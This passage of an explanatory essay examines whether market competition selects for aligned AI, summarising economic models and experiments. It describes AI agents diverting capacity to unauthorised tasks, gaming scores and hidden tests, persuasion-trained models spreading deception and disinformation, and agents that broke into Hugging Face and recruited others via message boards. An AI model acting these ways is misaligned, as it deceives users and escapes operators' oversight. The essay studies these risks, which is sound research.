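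This happens because a small bias is much harder to detect than a large one, so as the bias shrinks, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in reproduction. In an invented example, a bias of *d* raises a machine's growth by *d* per generation and lowers it by 100*d*² through the market. A 5% bias gains 5% and loses 25%, so it disappears. A 0.5% bias gains 0.5% and loses 0.25%, so it spreads. Even if the market were 100 times as sensitive, biases below 0.01% would still spread.

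Small biases spread slowly, however. In the less sensitive market, no bias grows by more than 0.25% per generation relative to honest machines, so doubling its relative numbers takes at least 280 generations or so. In the more sensitive market, it takes at least 28,000 or so. Better detection therefore gives people much more time, in which they could notice that consumption was falling and respond in a way that Ely and Szentes leave out of the model, such as banning the machines. Lo and Zhao warn that, because selection is slow, the alignment people see early on may differ considerably from what eventually lasts.

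Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. The agents are farmers who grow either barley or hops and must trade to make beer. Each decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms, following a short written constitution that it revises after every round. An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so generosity tends to disappear. In Chassang's simulations with language models, it disappeared quickly.

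Generous agents can defend themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. If a fraction *p* of farmers do this and partners meet at random, a generous farmer trades with probability *p* and invests half the proceeds, while a selfish farmer trades with probability 1 − *p* and invests everything. The generous farmers grow faster only if *p*/2 > 1 − *p*, so they must make up more than two-thirds of the population. Below that share, they lose trading partners as well as giving beer away, and their numbers collapse. In the simulations, such rules kept humans supplied for longer but eventually failed.

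A more pragmatic rule did best. Agents that shared their beer and shunned outsiders only while they were a large majority stayed more generous, and for longer, than agents following the other rules. This is evidence that some rules survive competition much better than others, but it comes from a toy economy where agents can read each other's constitutions before trading. A real agent that reads another's instructions still doesn't know whether the other will follow them.

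Chassang also considers how traits might have spread among the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Plausibly, ideas spread instead, as agents that had departed from their instructions used message boards to win over others. An operator that replaced the model could have the same trouble again if the new agents read the old messages.

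## What market competition selects for

Competition may remove bad AI systems even when operators can't tell what they are selecting. Rivals can undercut an operator that keeps a bad system, and customers can leave a developer that sells bad ones. Someone who expects economic pressure to eliminate bad systems can therefore accept that many operators are careless.

### The old argument from survival

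Economists made this argument about companies long before AI. In 1950 Armen Alchian asked how economists could assume that firms maximise profit when managers face too much uncertainty to know how. He answered that managers don't need to know, because the firms that happen to do the right thing survive in the market. He compared them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned their route. In 1953 Milton Friedman used the same idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that a firm that strays far from doing so, for whatever reason, tends to run out of money.

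The argument is attractive here because it works even if no operator understands AI. But Alchian's example also shows that survival proves little. The surviving travellers may be terrible drivers, and if someone moved the petrol stations to another road, different travellers would survive even though nobody had changed course.

Companies need profit to survive, and a less efficient company can be more profitable. For example, a concrete plant with competitors nearby might make a cubic metre for $80 and sell it for $90, while a plant with no competitor within driving distance spends $100 and charges $130. If a slump cuts both prices by $15, the efficient plant loses $5 on every cubic metre and eventually closes, while the wasteful one still earns $15.

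Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Earlier researchers had mostly measured productivity by revenue, which makes a plant that charges high prices look efficient. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affect whether a producer survives. Because efficient producers tend to charge less, the revenue measure had mixed up the two effects and understated both. In the 2005 version, they suggested that entrants may have been displacing less profitable businesses that were not necessarily less productive.

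This partly supports the economic reply, since efficiency did help producers survive, and by more than economists had thought. But it also means an AI system can last for the same reason as the isolated concrete plant. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of its first retirement because users were attached to it, and that attachment had little to do with how well the model did its work.

### Whether customers will insist on alignment

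Competition would favour aligned AI if customers paid for alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that they will. He told people who mainly want to win the race to build advanced AI that they might need to solve alignment before they have a product they can sell.

He argued that nobody will let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected the public to pay little attention at first and then react suddenly, as Americans did to Covid-19 when they went from near-indifference in February 2020 to lockdowns a few weeks later. Journalists, employees, company boards and governments would all demand assurance, and a company that could only call its system "probably" safe would be unable to deploy it. He thought even a 50% chance of this happening would make a solution to alignment extremely valuable. His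 argument also applies when extinction isn't a risk, because companies won't use a system across the economy if they can't rely on it to obey the law.

A government directive took Fable 5 off the market soon after its launch, and Anthropic returned it to the market only after adding a safeguard. Critics of Aschenbrenner's argument accept that companies have to solve the safety problems that block sales, but worry about those that don't. A company can satisfy its customers with a system that only looks safe, and may then believe it has done enough.

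George Akerlof used the example of used cars in 1970 to describe what can happen in a market where buyers can't judge quality. To apply this to AI, suppose an aligned system is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $90 to supply, while a misaligned one is worth $60 and costs $50. If half the systems on sale are aligned and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $80. Suppliers of aligned systems then lose at least $10 on every sale and leave the market, although buyers who could recognise their product would have paid $95.

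Aschenbrenner's best answer is that regulators, journalists and professional testers will also judge AI systems, and they can look much harder than an ordinary customer. This is convincing for dramatic faults but less so for concealed ones, and Aschenbrenner himself thought that existing methods of supervision would fail once AI systems did work too complicated for people to check. To catch concealed faults, the public would have to demand proof that is hard to fake, and somebody would have to know how to produce it.

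### Wages as a restraint on AI agents

Markets might also restrain a misaligned agent without anybody replacing it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks what happens when such an agent stays in service and the prices around it change. If the agent diverts an amount b of its computing capacity A to an unauthorised task, it is left with A − b for useful work, and it chooses b to maximise

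m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on how much useful AI work the firm gets. f is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which the owner doesn't value. Each extra unit of capacity the agent diverts to that task adds less to its score than the one before. X is the total capacity diverted by all agents in the economy, and m(X) is the share of its profit that a firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits everyone. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity, so the agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as it takes from expected profit.

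In the model, falling wages limit how much capacity agents divert, because useful AI work and human work complement each other. If agents across the economy divert more capacity, employees have less useful AI work to build on, and firms want fewer of them at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ everybody again. Lower wages raise the profit from each remaining unit of useful AI work, and the agents, which care somewhat about profit, move some capacity back to useful work.

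This restraint is real, but it lowers output, wages and profits while it operates, and workers bear part of the cost of diversion they did not cause. It also works only if the agent cares about the firm's profit, because an agent that valued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

When Pinter lowers the share of tasks that still need people from 65% to 55% while holding AI capacity fixed, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. Wages restrain the agents less, but diversion falls because useful AI work can replace labour in more tasks and so earns more. Output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%. If automation also led firms to install more AI, the extra capacity could cancel out the fall in diversion.

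### Two outcomes in the same economy

Diversion also creates an externality by raising the risk of a common loss. The loss occurs with probability q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how fast the risk grows with it. If it occurs, only a fraction ρ of income survives, so a firm can expect to keep a share m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q of its profit.

The loss reduces profit but not the agent's score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with the score, so agents divert more, which raises the risk again. Wages have the opposite effect, and the balance between the two effects depends on how much diversion there already is. Pinter notes that this feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profit.

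In Pinter's main example, the same economy with the same agents can settle in very different places. A common loss in this example destroys 99% of income, and diverting 10% of all capacity brings a 39% chance of it. Pinter's equations have three solutions:

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | Chance of the loss | Share of profit that firms can expect to keep |
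|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 2% |

If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their profit, so useful work is worth doing and they divert little. If they expect a great deal of diversion, the profit will probably be lost anyway, so they pursue the score and divert a lot. The solution at 35% is a tipping point. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they divert more than they expected, and as they keep revising their expectations, diversion rises to 87%. If they expect slightly less, diversion falls to 3%. Pinter adds that this describes how expectations would update in the model, not the path a real economy would follow.

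Agents put the same weight on the score in all three rows. If that weight rose by about 18%, the low-diversion outcome would disappear. The high-diversion outcome would disappear only if the weight fell by about 27%, so it could be harder for an economy to leave that outcome than to enter it. Below that lower weight, agents would still value the score but would divert nothing, because even the first unit diverted would cost more in profit than it added to the score. A misaligned agent would then behave just like an aligned one until conditions changed.

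The example depends on alarming assumptions. Pinter proves that there is only one outcome if the risk is low enough. With the other numbers unchanged, a single outcome is guaranteed if diverting 10% of capacity brings less than about a 25% chance of the loss. So the possibility of a sudden collapse into mass diversion is a reason to worry about economies in which AI agents are already very dangerous.

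Pinter also finds that firms in a single-industry economy install too much AI, because no firm accounts for how its own purchases affect wages or the common risk. In one example, firms install a capacity of 1, when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, the result can reverse. For instance, more AI in the device industry can make software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws the software agent back to useful work. A small expansion of AI in the right industry raised human welfare in 25 of the 27 variants Pinter tried.

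### What checking does, and where the numbers come from

Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests that stop an agent from getting credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. In the model, checking reduces the weight that the agent puts on its score, and each additional step costs more than the last. In the example with three solutions, enough checking to halve that weight would leave zero diversion as the only solution.

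Without a common risk, firms would check slightly too much. When all firms check more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each owner earns less from the extra useful work than expected. With a common risk, checking also protects other firms, so firms may check too little or too much, depending on whether this benefit outweighs the effect on wages.

Pinter reaches a clearer conclusion about moving money from AI capacity to checking. If all firms shift a little money this way from what they would choose on their own, useful output stays almost the same, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Diversion falls, which lowers the common risk, and people are better off. This supports requiring operators to spend more on checking and less on buying AI, although the model assumes that checking works, which would no longer hold if an agent learned to pass the hidden tests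 too.

Pinter had no data on how much capacity real agents divert, and so asked versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok for three assessments each of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Without a common risk, the AI models estimated that agents would divert between 1% and 6.5% of capacity. If agents diverted 10%, the AI models estimated a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of a common loss, after which people would keep 80–90% of their income. With these figures, Pinter's model has a single outcome with little diversion, and the common risk raises diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point.

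The low diversion is mostly an input to the analysis, as Pinter acknowledges, and the models had no better evidence about it than anyone else. AI systems are also a questionable source on how often AI systems misbehave. The models' more pessimistic scenarios look very different, and in two of the 36 the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Even the reassuring figures are only moderately reassuring, because half of the assessments put diversion at roughly 2% of capacity or less, which an operator would struggle to notice on its bill.

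### A market of twenty agents

In Pinter's model, agents' aims never change and no agent goes out of business. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which agents do go out of business. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In every round, each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as one five-digit multiplication minus another, and received 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, correct or not.

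The agents started with 1,000 units. In one market, Pilgrim and colleagues fined them 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. In another, they charged one unit per output token and didn't fine mistakes. When an agent's balance fell below zero, they replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a comparison group without payments, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times.

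| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Removed at random | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Both markets produced the behavior they rewarded. But charging for tokens also made the agents much less accurate, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, and the instructions that saved tokens discouraged it from doing so. By the end, agents charged for tokens had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market had "Double-check your calculations".

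The agents didn't plan this outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues never told them about the payments or bankruptcies, gave them no feedback and let them keep no memory between rounds. The model that rewrote the instructions wasn't given the rules either. The survivors happened to start with behaviour that suited the market, like the travellers in Alchian's example who started on the right road.

Both markets put agents under strong pressure. In the market with fines, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round and would usually be bankrupt by the fifth round. In the other market, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt about as fast. Agents there had to use 100 tokens or fewer to break even. The average agent was still using 160 in the last round, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

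In the random comparison, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make instructions more thorough. If so, selection may account for only about half of the improvement in the market with fines. The fall to 10% went against this upward drift, which strengthens the evidence that the price of tokens caused it.

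Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy rises with token use. Their market was unusual in that the customer paid the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. They point out that agents who do poor work are less likely to succeed where somebody checks it, but that in some fields nobody does or can. The companies that overspent on tokens in 2026 are now trying to cut the cost. Most of them presumably notice when a program stops working, but they may not notice when a report that nobody reads closely becomes slightly less reliable. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that would put a price on both tokens and mistakes.

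### Winning customers, votes and attention

Customers usually do pay more for answers they like, which creates a different problem. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The title refers to a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children. Some writers on AI use his name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value.

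The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. After training, another AI model checked messages about 1,024 new items in each field for deception and other harms.

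In El and Zou's headline figures, a 6.3% gain in sales comes with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the sales and election pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The table instead gives the gain and harms for the same trained model, using text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained one 55% of the time.

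| | Model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages with the fault, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |

About 17 of Qwen's 1,024 social media posts contained disinformation before training, and about 49 did afterwards. In one example, the trained model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

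The sales result is much weaker. The rise from 2.3% to 2.6% amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, the trained and untrained models had identical rates of misrepresentation. Some harms fell after training. For example, disinformation in Llama's social media posts dropped from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the posts also won more often.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The study is therefore good evidence that training for approval can increase deception, but weak evidence that it always does.

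The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to real people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Buyers choose before finding out whether a pitch was true. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real customer could return the product, and American law prohibits deceptive selling, so sellers would bear some of the cost that the simulation left out. Voters can't undo their choice in the same way, and people who scroll past a false post probably never learn that it was false.

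Suppliers can also refuse to take part. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's public service, OpenAI blocked the election material. El and Zou found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### When rival misaligned models serve the user

Competition can also make misaligned systems useful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some conditions a person who can choose between several misaligned AI models does about as well as someone with a perfectly aligned one.

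Their example is a doctor who uses AI models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each model has two goals: for patients to get better and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose the doctor has 100 patients, and drug A is best for 50 of them and drug B for the other 50. If the doctor uses company B's model, which always recommends drug B, 50 patients get the wrong drug and company A sells nothing. Company A can then offer a model that gives honest advice. The doctor switches to it, all 100 patients get the right drug, and company A sells to 50 of them. Company B can't win the doctor back with a model that recommends drug B to everyone.

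The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' interests matches the user's interests, apart from a constant. No model has to be close to aligned, provided their biases cancel out. If the match is off by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every action in every situation, the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model.

Collina and colleagues prove this for three kinds of user, each with further conditions. The first consults every model and responds to them optimally, in a situation where an aligned model could have led them to the best choice. The second consults every model, reports their own beliefs honestly and usually picks the option that looks best. The third tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves them best, as a company might choose a supplier. This third case needs the fewest assumptions.

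The last case can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the user has settled on a model that leaves them more than 2ε worse off than an aligned one would. Any developer could win the user by offering the aligned model's behaviour instead. If the situation is stable, no developer wants to do this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the aligned model would produce. But a weighted average of the developers' interests is nearly the same as the user's interests, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off in the present outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

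The condition fails if all the models share a bias. Neither drug company, for example, wants the doctor to conclude that a patient needs no drug. If each model assigns every prescription a value 0.2 higher than the doctor does, no weighting of the models removes the difference. The best weighting is then off by 0.1, and the guarantee allows the doctor to do 0.2 worse than with an aligned model. AI developers use similar training methods and human feedback, so shared biases, such as a tendency to flatter, seem very likely, and adding more models would not help with them.

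Collina and colleagues tested whether models' biases cancel out. For 1,000 moral scenarios, they used an AI model with simple instructions in place of a person and made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single copy. For film ratings, where they used people's average scores, the reduction was more than 70%. In opinion polls, combinations of up to nine models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did.

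Rewording one set of instructions produces nearly random errors, which are the easiest to cancel. But Collina and colleagues found similar results when the copies started from six different outlooks, such as a utilitarian's or a lawyer's. A plain average sometimes did worse than the best single model, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets with up to six developers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second developer usually brought a significant gain.

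Collina and colleagues admit that they assume a lot of the user, who must interpret the models' advice correctly and know how well each model would serve them. This is a demanding version of the economic reply's first premise. A model that served the customer well only during the trial period would still win their business. The guarantee also covers only the user, so rival recommendation systems might compete to give each person exactly the posts they want and leave society just as polarised as Mark's did.

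### What is priced, and what comes with it

Markets select for what customers pay for, along with any traits that accompany it. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for mistakes, careful working spread among them, although nobody paid for it. When they charged agents for tokens, wrong answers spread. Alignment can spread in the same way if it accompanies something that sells. Some aligned behaviour clearly does, since a coding model that fakes its tests wastes its customer's time. How an AI system treats strangers, or behaves in situations that no customer has seen, affects sales much less.

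Operators can change what the market selects for by fining suppliers for hidden faults. The solvent company's rival agent, for example, saves effort by occasionally inventing a reference. Suppose each invented reference saves its supplier 50 cents. If the company checks one reference in 50 and deducts $50 from the supplier's fee for each fake it finds, an invented reference costs the supplier $1 on average, so honest suppliers earn more.

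If the checker catches only one fake in four, the average cost of a fake drops to 25 cents and inventing references becomes profitable again. The company would then have to check more than one reference in 25, or deduct more for each fake. A larger deduction would also cost honest suppliers more whenever the checker wrongly flagged a real reference. No deduction would discourage faults the company has not thought to check for, such as copying its confidential files to an outside server.
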